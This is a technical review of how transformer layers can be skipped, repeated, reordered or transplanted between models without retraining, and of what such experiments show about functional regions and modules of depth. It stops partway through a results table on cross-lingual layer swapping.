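# Modular structure in pretrained language models, and whether it can be rearranged without retraining

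## Layers, modules and what rearranging a model means

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Pythia-1B, a small research model, has 16 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and the layers run in one fixed order throughout training. Since 2023, researchers have skipped, repeated and shuffled the layers of trained models, and moved layers from one model into another, without changing any weights. The rearranged models often still work, and occasionally they work better. David Noel Ng reported in a blog post that running a block of layers twice can raise accuracy. His report prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026),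 in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, to look for the effect in the model Qwen3-8B.

Such results fit several interpretations. The strongest is that a trained model consists of distinct parts with distinct jobs, and that a person can rearrange those parts. Choosing between these interpretations requires some knowledge of what a layer does to its input.

### How a token passes through the stack

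The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector that may have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, and it serves as the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given depth of the model. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe the layer in four steps: it rescales the hidden state to a standard size and feeds it to attention; adds the result to the hidden state; rescales the sum and feeds it to the feed-forward network; and adds that result as well. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state once more, a matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for every token in the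 vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Both parts of the layer add to the hidden state, and neither overwrites it. If f_l stands for everything that layer l adds, attention and feed-forward together, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l. (The attention part of f_l also depends on the earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) Substituting this equation into itself for all N layers gives

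h_N = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_N(h_(N−1))

The final hidden state is the embedding plus one contribution from each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

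Rearrangement is conceivable because each layer adds its output to its input and passes on a vector of the same length, so any layer can follow any other and the arithmetic still works. If layer l is removed, layer l+1 receives h_(l−1), which still contains everything the earlier layers added. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, showed how much this addition matters in image classifiers. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer's output replaces the one before, accuracy fell to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, which adds as transformers do, most single deletions made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted more layers or shuffled the order.

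A sum can mislead, though, because its terms are not independent. The term f_2(h_1) depends on h_1, which already contains the output of layer 1. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate this dependence for a layer i followed by a layer j as

δ_ij(h) = f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

that is, what layer j adds when layer i has run, minus what it would have added otherwise. If δ is zero, the two layers merely sit in sequence. Across seven models from three families, the size of δ for neighbouring layers, relative to everything layer j adds, rose from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the earliest checkpoint to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end of training. (The ratio compares sizes and is not a share of the update; it can exceed 1.) Kim and Lim extended the formula to groups of up to six adjacent layers and then subtracted from the hidden state what each group computes only jointly. In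 all 35 combinations of model and group size this hurt the prediction of text more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. The residual stream guarantees that a rearranged model will run. It doesn't guarantee that the layers will find the input they depend on.

### Five operations and one notation

A path is the sequence of layers a token passes through. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) treat the layers of a trained model as functions that can be called in any order and any number of times. They write a path as π = (i_1, …, i_K), where each i is a layer number and the layers are applied in the order listed. The table shows the main operations on a nine-layer model, where a "block" is a contiguous run of layers.

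| Operation | Change | Path | Layer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard order | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 9 |
| Skip | Leave out layer 5 | 1 2 3 4 6 7 8 9 | 8 |
| Repeat, or loop | Run block 4–6 twice | 1 2 3 4 5 6 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 12 |
| Swap | Exchange layers 4 and 5 | 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 9 | 9 |
| Reorder | Reverse block 3–7 | 1 2 7 6 5 4 3 8 9 | 9 |
| Transplant | Take block 4–6 from model B | 1 2 3 4B 5B 6B 7 8 9 | 9 |

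When layers 4 to 6 are repeated, the run is standard through layer 6. Layer 4 then runs again, but on h_6 instead of the h_3 it always received in training. It adds f_4(h_6), a vector the model never computed in training, and layers 5 and 6 then add their own outputs. Layer 7, which always received h_6 in training, now receives h_6 plus these three terms. The repeat adds a third more computation but no extra weights in memory. In general, running a block of n layers R times in an N-layer model takes N + (R−1)n layer runs, here 9 + 3 = 12.

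So a repeat creates two mismatches, one where the block starts again and one where the later layers receive its output. These can substantially reduce accuracy. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three times in a row, trying every possible start and end layer. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, every version scored below the unaltered model, and some scored close to chance.

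Transplanting a block between separately trained models adds another difficulty, because the models may store the same information along different directions. The block may then be unable to use the information in its new model, even if both models' vectors have the same number of dimensions. The directions can differ because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing a model's behaviour.

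### What would count as a module

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) observes that AI research has no well-defined notion of a neural module. A useful starting point is *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which describes systems as nearly decomposable when the interactions among their parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within them. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each part therefore behaves nearly independently of the others over a short time, and depends on them only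 in aggregate over a long time. A room's temperature depends on how warm the next room is overall, and hardly at all on which of that room's cubicles started warm.

In a transformer, the rooms might be blocks of layers. Layers inside a block would rely heavily on one another's exact output, while the rest of the model would rely only on what the block as a whole adds to the residual stream. A module in this sense is a part that does an identifiable job, depends little on the inner workings of other parts, and can be removed, reused or moved with predictable effect.

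That definition combines specialisation, separability and reusability, and a network can have one without the others. A part is specialised if it contributes more to one job than to the rest. Separability is stricter, because damage to the part must impair its own job and spare the others. Neuroscientists test for it with a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but not function B, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to small networks trained on cognitive tasks. In one type of network, knocking out sets of neurons produced no double dissociation, but knocking out suitably chosen directions in the combined activity of all the neurons did. A part can therefore be separable without matching any unit in a diagram of the network, whether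 that unit is a neuron or a whole layer.

A part of a network is reusable if it does the same job when something else calls on it. Parts can be separable without being reusable, as Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained networks to compute two sums at once, a + b and c + d, then froze the weights and identified which ones each sum needed. When they removed every weight that the first sum needed from an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input step by step, accuracy on that sum dropped to 2% and accuracy on the other stayed at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. They concluded that typical networks specialise but do not reuse, which gives some reason to doubt that a block of layers called a second time will do its job again.

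### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim, tolerance, is that a trained model keeps working under at least some rearrangements. Supporting it requires scores that stay well above chance on many altered paths. If performance collapsed at every change, as it did in the VGG network, the claim would be refuted. Tolerance does not explain why the model keeps working.

The claim about regions is that a model's depth divides into ranges whose layers share a role. The pattern of damage matters more than the amount in testing this claim. The same operation should have a different kind of effect at different depths, and the change should come at about the same depth across tasks and methods of measurement. If that depth varied widely from test to test, it would count against regions. Csordás, Manning and Potts found such a change in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half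 changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less and barely affected the processing of later tokens, although the late layers mattered just as much for the token being predicted.

However, unequal damage from skipping different layers is weak evidence on its own that the layers have different roles. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) notes that an early layer's contribution passes through more subsequent layers, so skipping an early layer may do more harm simply because of its position.

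The most demanding claim is that the model contains discrete, reusable modules. If it does, repeating or moving a particular block should have a specific effect, and shifting the block's borders by a layer or two should spoil that effect. The effect should also be limited to one ability, and the block should do recognisably the same job in its new place. Gains would count against modules if they faded gradually as the borders moved, if any block of similar length and depth produced them, or if they came merely from disturbing the model. To test the last possibility, Lys and colleagues included a control that replaced the effect of the repeated block with random noise of equal size, which usually did worse than the repeat.

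A model that tolerates having its parts removed or rearranged is not necessarily modular, because other structures can produce the same tolerance. Veit and colleagues explained the tolerance they found in residual networks without appealing to modules. Signals can pass through each unit of a residual network or bypass it, so a network of n units contains 2^n routes from input to output. Deleting one unit closes half of the routes and leaves the other half intact, so the network behaves like a large ensemble that has lost some members. Tolerance could also arise if each layer makes a small correction of much the same kind, since removing one layer would then do little harm and the order would hardly matter.

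On both of these accounts, the model survives because its layers are to some degree interchangeable, which is close to the opposite of modularity. Removing a part that does a job nothing else does should damage the model. A model that tolerated every rearrangement equally well would be poor evidence for modules, and a strict pipeline of specialised stages might tolerate none. If a model has modules, it should tolerate cuts between them well and cuts inside them poorly. Kim and Lim's results leave open whether this happens. Strong joint computation among neighbouring layers is expected inside a module, but it supports the existence of modules only if it weakens at their borders.

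### What "without retraining" leaves in

"Without retraining" means that the model's weights stay fixed, and a model kept this way is called frozen. This rules out further training on text, including the brief fine-tuning that engineers sometimes use after removing layers to help the remaining ones adjust. It still allows changes to the computation that leave the weights alone. Lys and colleagues, for example, got small gains from repeated blocks only after averaging the repeated hidden states with those of the standard run. Li and colleagues kept their language model frozen but trained a separate small network to pick a path for each question, so part of their system was still trained.

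Even when no component is trained, someone has to choose the path. A 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B has 666 contiguous blocks that one could repeat, and if each layer can be skipped, run once or run twice, there are more than 10^17 possible paths. Researchers choose among them with a probe task, a short test that a program can score automatically, and keep the path that scores best. This is fitting in the statistical sense, because the test results determine the path, which is a setting of the model, even though the weights stay the same.

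Simon's essay illustrates where the information comes from with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred positions. A blind search for the combination would take about fifty billion billion attempts, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, about five hundred are enough. In a search over layers, this feedback comes from the answer key.

When a search picks the version of a model with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the version's true accuracy. Suppose that all 666 repeated-block versions of a model had a true accuracy of 50% and that their errors were independent. On a test of 100 questions, the best score among them would probably be around 65%. Real versions share most of their computation, so their errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Scoring the chosen version on questions that weren't used to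 choose it avoids this problem. Lys and colleagues picked their block on WinoGrande and then kept it fixed for the other tests. Gemma 2 2B went from 68.75% to 69.53% on WinoGrande, from 25.02% to 26.00% on school mathematics problems, and from 80.30% down to 80.01% on easy science questions. The margin of error on the first two tests was above one point, which is larger than either gain, and the WinoGrande score also benefits from the block having been chosen on that test.

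The risk of overfitting grows when the search picks a new path for every question. Li and colleagues did this as a diagnosis, with the correct answer as the reward, and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from 1.3% to 41.8%. Because this oracle search uses the correct answers to pick the paths, its score is only an upper bound on the accuracy achievable in use. On multiple-choice tests the bound can be very loose, because if ten paths each gave an independent random answer from four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the work on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they found that the paths had overfitted to the position of the correct option in the list instead of adapting to the content of the questions, even though the models' weights never changed.

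## What removing, swapping and comparing layers shows about regions of depth

In the simplest experiments on a frozen model, the researcher removes or moves each layer in turn and reports the damage each time. These experiments are a good place to start testing the claim about regions because the researcher doesn't search for the path through the layers that scores best.

### Removing one layer at a time

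*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test that deleted layers from a transformer, as Veit and colleagues had done with image classifiers. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly.

Engineers soon used this tolerance to make models smaller. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by a score they called block influence, where "block" means a single layer:

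BI_i = 1 − average of [ h_(i−1) · h_i / (|h_(i−1)| |h_i|) ]

Here h_(i−1) is the hidden state entering layer i, and h_i is the hidden state leaving it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the average is over the tokens of some unlabelled text. A layer that leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged scores 0. Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring layers and did no further training. Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, lost about 27% of its parameters, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 45.39% to 43.96%.

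Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the shortened model kept 86% of its original score. This average overstates how much ability it kept, because the full model already scored near chance on some of the tests. On CMNLI, where the answer is one of three labels, it scored 32.99% before the cut and 32.95% after. On XSum, which requires the model to write a summary, its score fell from 19.40 to 0.67, though the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama2 kept three quarters of its score. A model can evidently still pick the right answer from a list after it has lost the ability to write a summary, so multiple-choice scores alone can make layers look more dispensable than they are.

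Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a broader survey in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by removing each layer in turn and by swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept between 72 and 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, but the damage varied with depth. In the middle layers, both changes did little harm, and swapping two layers did less than removing one. Removing or displacing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The model's probabilities spread over a large part of the vocabulary instead of concentrating on one wrong token.

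Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, since it moves each token from the embedding's directions to those that the rest of the model uses. Without it, the later layers get vectors unlike any they received in training. The last layer is also a special case. Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its feed-forward part raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention part raised it to 7.65. They think the feed-forward part matters more because it works with the unembedding to turn the hidden state into a choice of token.

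The layers at each end of the stack therefore do identifiable jobs that no other part of the model does. Deleting one layer at a time reveals much less about the layers in between. A model may still score well without a given middle layer because other layers duplicate its work, because its contribution is small, or because the benchmark doesn't test what it does.

### Rearranging the middle of the stack

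Altering many middle layers at once is a harder test. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom receives a canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. If the middle painters all understand the same kind of canvas, removing some of them or changing their order should not ruin the picture.

Sun and colleagues kept the first and last few layers of Llama2-7B in place and changed a block of middle layers, which they widened until it covered almost the whole model. They tested each version on science questions, common sense, pronoun resolution, word prediction and school mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that 0 matched random guessing and 1 matched the unaltered model. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful.

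| Change | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Repeat the centre layer | Every middle layer receives the weights of the centre layer |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Parallel | All of them read the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| Reverse | They run from last to first |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Looped parallel | The parallel arrangement runs three times in a row |

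Most of these versions got worse gradually as the stretch grew. The exception was repeating the centre layer, which soon brought the model down to guessing. Filling the gap with copies of one layer did far more harm than leaving it empty. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. The result does rule out the simplest account of tolerance, on which every middle layer makes the same small correction, because the copies would then have been adequate substitutes. But missing functions can't explain why the copies did worse than nothing, since the skipped version lacked the same functions. When Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of the two versions, those of the skipped version followed the normal pattern, while in the repeated version they drifted further apart at each pass. Adding the same kind of update again and again apparently carried the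 hidden state outside the range that the later layers can use. (Running a whole block twice, with its layers in their usual order, is a different operation, since it removes nothing.)

Reversing the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so a layer can add something useful even when its input comes from a different layer than in training. Shuffling them randomly did even less harm. Sun and colleagues point out that a shuffle, unlike a full reversal, leaves some pairs of layers in their original order.

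The parallel version needs a closer look. If M layers all read the hidden state h and the model averages their outputs, the result is

h + (1/M) × [ f_1(h) + f_2(h) + … + f_M(h) ]

so a single pass adds only one M-th of what the layers would have added in sequence. Running the arrangement again makes up some of the difference. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to M, which this arithmetic would lead one to expect. They suggest something more interesting, namely that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels waits for the body of a car. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

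Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes, while tests of common sense and pronouns held up better. In one GSM8K problem, the parallel version set up the right multiplications but got them wrong, giving 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning depends more on the order of the layers than tasks that mostly require knowing what words mean. Part of the gap on GSM8K may come from the test's format, because the model has to write out a solution of many tokens, any of which can spoil the answer. On a multiple-choice test, a slightly damaged model may still rank the right option first. ARC is a multiple-choice test, however, so the format doesn't explain why its scores also fell quickly.

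Sun and colleagues found that Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had similar scores when the same share of their layers was skipped. Tolerance to these changes varied more between model families. Mistral-7B resembled Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was more fragile, especially when its layers were reordered, even though all three models add each layer's output to the residual stream. The architecture makes this tolerance possible, but training seems to determine how much of it a model has.

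How well a model appears to tolerate changes to its layers also depends on the operation tested. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, distinguishes two tests of redundancy that are often conflated. In a replacement test, layer i receives a copy of layer j's weights, so the model runs j twice and loses i. In an interchange test, i and j trade places and both still run. Garcia measured the damage as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Interchange never did more damage than replacement in any pair of layers tested. As in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the models tolerated moving layers better than replacing them. In Pythia models, the difference between the two tests grew during training, which would make sense if the layers start out alike and become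 specialised.

In Qwen3-8B, removing layers that the interchange test marked as safe did several times less damage than removing those that the replacement test marked as safe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two selections did equal damage. A claim that a given share of a model's layers is redundant therefore means little unless it specifies the test and the model.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a model's layers divide by depth into four stages, each with its own kind of computation. Their work was later published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

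The first stage is detokenization. Many tokens are only pieces of words, so the early layers would have to join them into words and names before later layers could use them. Consistent with this, attention in the early layers goes mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and attention becomes less local in deeper layers. For example, attention head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece.

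In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds a representation of what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the hidden state, to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. It stayed below 65% on a two-way choice, so the probes recovered only part of the distinction. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to intermediate hidden states, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Near the depth where probe accuracy peaked, the predictions were still spread over many tokens, so the hidden state held some information about meaning before the logit lens gave a confident prediction.

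The predictions begin to narrow at around half depth, where Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction ensembling. Feed-forward neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens also appear at about this depth in all 16 models they examined, and become more common in later layers. In the fourth stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens take over. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its predictions even narrower, which fits a sharpening role.

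The evidence for the four stages is uneven. The deletion and swap tests separate the first layer, a tolerant middle range and, in some models, the last layer. They show no border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, because both lie in the tolerant range. The evidence for that border comes mainly from the logit lens and neuron counts. The logit lens detects predictions only in the form that the unembedding reads, so it could miss a word that the model computed earlier and stored along other directions. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and allow that several stages can occur within one layer.

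### Comparing hidden states across layers and languages

Other studies compare hidden states within an intact model. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of layers. In the 40 layers of Llama2-13B, they found that the layers fell into groups, with layer 0 (the first), layers 1 to 3, a large middle, and the last layer or two. Lad and colleagues found similar square patches in layer-by-layer comparisons of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs.

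Because the residual stream is a running sum, the hidden states after neighbouring layers would be similar even if every layer did something unrelated to the rest. If each layer added a vector of equal length, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, then ignoring the embedding, the cosine similarity between the hidden states after layers i and j (with i < j) would be √(i/j), or 0.71 for layers 10 and 20. Similarity would therefore fade smoothly with distance. The measurements are informative at the edges, where similarity drops more abruptly than a running sum would produce.

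In his second blog post on the subject, David Noel Ng tests whether meaning or language determines where a hidden state lies. He ran 64 sentences through Qwen3.5-27B, one for each combination of eight topics and eight languages, and compared the hidden states of all 2,016 pairs at each layer. 224 pairs share only a topic, 224 share only a language, and 1,568 share neither. If a layer represents meaning independently of language, pairs that share a topic should have more similar hidden states than pairs that share a language.

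The comparison works only if one first centres the vectors by subtracting the average of all 64 from each. The hidden states of a language model tend to share a large component that has nothing to do with any particular sentence, and this makes almost every pair look nearly identical. Suppose the shared component has length 10 and each sentence has its own part of length 1, at right angles to it. Two sentences whose own parts are unrelated then have a cosine of 0.99, and two whose own parts point in opposite directions have a cosine of 0.98. After centring, these cosines become 0 and −1.

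Ng divides the model into encoding layers at the start, middle layers where a sentence's topic matters more than its language, and decoding layers at the end, which return to the form of a particular language. The test is small, with eight topics, and similarity can't establish that later layers use what the sentences have in common. A model might contain a shared representation of meaning and still rely on language-specific information stored alongside it.

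Evidence from training data also points to the middle layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how strongly each training text affects the output for a given query, and which of nine groups of layers contain the weights that carry the effect. The influence was concentrated in the middle layers for English-to-Mandarin translation, mathematics and programming, while for passages the model had memorised it was concentrated in the upper layers. When the calculation used only the middle layers, the influential training texts tended to share the query's theme. This method neither compares hidden states nor removes layers, so its agreement with Ng's division gives that division some independent support. But across many queries as a whole, the influence was spread evenly over the layers, so the concentration is specific to certain kinds of task.

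Westerhoff and colleagues compared similarity with damage most directly, measuring both on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. To measure similarity, they converted the hidden state at 37 depths (the embedding and the output of each layer) into next-token probabilities and computed the KL divergence between every two depths. To measure damage, they tested the model on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, repeating every contiguous block of layers in one set of tests and skipping every block in another.

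The similarity map has a sharp edge at layer 6, and accuracy collapsed whenever a repeated or skipped block contained layers from both sides of it. After about layer 25, the layers resemble one another, and skipping them made little difference to accuracy. Repeating a block between these two points could raise accuracy slightly.

Repeating blocks gives better evidence for the edge at layer 6 than skipping them. Skipping a block that crosses the edge also removes some early layers, which is harmful in any case. Repeating a block removes nothing, so the damage must come from layers receiving hidden states that did not occur in training. If the layers form regions, a measure of similarity and a measure of damage should agree, as they do here. Westerhoff and colleagues describe the result as correlational and limited to one model and one benchmark.

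Similarity is nonetheless a poor guide to which individual layers can be removed, as Garcia's work on the same model shows. CKA ranks layer 7 of Qwen3-8B as the most dispensable, but removing it raises perplexity by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, which the interchange test ranks as most dispensable, raises it by 2.5%. When three layers are removed, the increase is 24.3% using CKA and 10.2% using the interchange test. Layer 7 is close to the early edge, where a layer can closely resemble its neighbours even though later layers depend on its output.

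### Redundancy and weak use of depth

Another possible explanation is that models tolerate changes because they use their depth poorly, and the layers that tolerate changes are just the ones that do little. Men et al. attribute this to where the model rescales its hidden state. In most current models, which use an arrangement called pre-norm, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the unscaled original. That running sum grows longer with depth, but the vectors added to it may not. If they don't, each addition changes the hidden state's direction less than the one before.

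In the simplified case of equal and unrelated additions, layer i has a block influence of 1 − √((i−1)/i), which is 0.11 for layer 5 and 0.02 for layer 30. The later layer looks six times less important although both add the same amount. To check the role of rescaling, Men and colleagues trained models with both arrangements. They found that a layer's input and output were more similar under pre-norm than under post-norm, the older alternative, which rescales after the addition. (The post-norm model became unstable after about 26 billion tokens, which shows why developers prefer pre-norm.) A low score deep in the stack may therefore reflect the pre-norm arrangement as much as what the layer does.

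By the same arithmetic, a high cosine between a layer's input and output does not necessarily mean the layer is redundant. *FoldGPT* (2024), another method for shrinking models, reports a cosine above 0.9 for most intermediate layers and takes this as a sign that they have a minimal role. But if a layer's addition is at right angles to its input, the cosine stays above 0.9 until the addition is almost half as long as the input, and a change of that size could decide the next token.

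Other evidence supports the deflationary reading more directly. Every text begins with the same marker token, which carries hardly any content, and some attention heads direct most of their attention to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these heads are mostly in the deeper layers, and that removing them leaves accuracy close to its original level in all the models tested. In the early layers, the pattern varied between models.

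In addition to their skipping tests on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for signs that models use more of their layers on problems with more steps, and found none. They also fitted linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end. Sun and colleagues obtained closely matching curves for three sizes of Llama2. If a larger model does spread a smaller model's computation over more layers, each layer does less of it, and removing one matters less.

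This critique weakens the case for modules more than the case for regions. Stretching preserves the order of the stages, and a model that spreads one kind of work over twenty layers still has a range of depth with a common role. That range would have no internal borders, though, so a block cut from it would be arbitrary. The critique also has limits, because the late layers that Csordás, Manning and Potts found unimportant for later tokens matter a good deal for the token being predicted. And if the middle layers were idle, reordering them would not have damaged arithmetic as much as it did in Sun and colleagues' work.

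### Sharp and gradual edges

Whether the regions are discrete depends on whether different measurements put their edges in the same place.

| Study | Model | Measurement | Early edge | Late edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-7B, 32 layers | Cosine similarity of hidden states | After the first 2 layers | Before the last 2 layers |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-13B, 40 layers | Cosine similarity of hidden states | After layer 3 | Before the last layer or two |
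| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Similarity of token probabilities; repeated and skipped blocks | Layer 6 | Layer 25 |
| Lad and colleagues | Several families | Logit lens and neuron counts | Approximate | About half depth for the start of prediction |

The early edge is well supported. It falls within roughly the first sixth of the stack in both Llama2 models and in Qwen3-8B, and in Qwen3-8B a behavioural test and a comparison of hidden states place it at the same layer. Deletion tests on many other models confirm that the first layer is special. The edge's exact position varies from the second layer in one model to the sixth in another, so anyone using it has to measure it in each model.

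The late edge is much less settled. It can lie at half depth, at about 70% of the stack or just before the last two layers, depending on the model and the measurement. The measurements probably detect different changes. Predictions start to narrow around the middle, the layers of Qwen3-8B become dispensable for multiple-choice questions some way after that, and the final conversion to a token happens in the last layer or two. These changes overlap, and no evidence so far shows that one of them marks the border of a region.

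The best available detail on the middle layers comes from Garcia's replacement tests on all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium. Nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs lie within layers 4 to 8. The similarity extends to layers 3 to 12, but weakens gradually towards the ends of that range, with no visible border. Layers at the start of the stack are much less interchangeable, with a KL divergence of 2.60 for layers 0 and 1, compared with 0.036 for layers 4 and 5. GPT-2-Medium is old and small, and Garcia finds that newer models behave differently under the same tests, so they may not show the same gradual weakening.

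On this evidence, a trained model has a distinct beginning, a specialised last step and a long middle whose role changes gradually. This supports functional regions in the weak sense but does not establish discrete ones. One reason for caution is that nearly all of these measurements are averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues note that individual tokens may go through the stages differently. If each token passed abruptly from one stage to the next, but at its own depth, the average would still change smoothly.

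## Moving layers from one model to another

When a frozen model repeats a block, the block reads hidden states from the wrong depth, but the weights that wrote them trained alongside its own. In a transplant, different weights write the hidden state. If layer l of model B runs after layer l−1 of model A, it adds

f_l^B(h_(l−1)^A)

and nothing in B's training prepared the layer for A's hidden states. A block that does its old job in a new model therefore comes closer to the definition of a module than a block that merely tolerates running twice. How hard the test is depends on how closely the two models are related, and most successful transplants have been between close relatives.

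### Goliath-120b

Goliath-120b, which appeared in November 2023, is an early example of "frankenmerging", the practice of stacking layers from several models without further training. It combines Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tunes of Meta's 80-layer Llama 2 70B. The model card, *Goliath 120B* by alpindale, lists the layer ranges. With X for Xwin, E for Euryale and layers numbered from 0, the path is

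X 0–15, E 8–23, X 17–31, E 25–39, X 33–47, E 41–55, X 49–63, E 57–71, X 65–79

(This assumes that each range on the card stops just before its end number. The total is then 137 layers, which fits the listed size of 118 billion parameters.)

Goliath goes back to an earlier layer position at each of the eight points where it switches between Xwin and Euryale. In training, Euryale's layer 8 always received the output of Euryale's layer 7, but in Goliath it receives the output of Xwin's layer 15. At the next switch, the output of Euryale's layer 23 goes into Xwin's layer 17. In total, 57 of the 80 layer positions run twice, once with each donor's weights. Because Goliath both combines layers from different models and repeats positions, even a clear improvement over its donors wouldn't show which change was responsible.

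The card reports no such improvement, and its benchmark section contains only the words "Coming soon". alpindale expects the Vicuna prompt format to work best because the first and last layers come mainly from Xwin, but reports no test of this. On this evidence, any claim that Goliath is better than its donors rests on users' impressions. It is still striking that the model produces coherent text, since jumping back to an earlier layer eight times, while switching between two sets of weights, could easily have produced gibberish. David Noel Ng later took this as a clue that repeating layers might help.

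According to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), few people had tried to improve on such recipes. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025) later replaced the guesswork with an automated search over stacks of layers from three models, one each for mathematics, code and general language. The search improved scores on common reasoning but found no better stack for mathematics or code. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that reordering layers harms arithmetic more than common sense.

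### Swapping layers between fine-tunes

A cleaner experiment swaps layers between models while keeping each layer at its original depth. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues did this in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) to get models to solve mathematics problems in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems to make mathematics models, and separately on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese to make language-specific models. Each run used only 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

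Bandarkar and colleagues chose which layers to exchange by looking at which weights had changed during training. Language training had mostly changed attention weights in the first and last few layers, while mathematics training had mostly changed the second half of the model. When they reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their original weights, the models kept their gains, so they replaced those layers with the ones from a language-trained model.

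The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The scores are averages over three mathematics models, three language models and their nine pairings.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | Mathematics model | Default swap | Best swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
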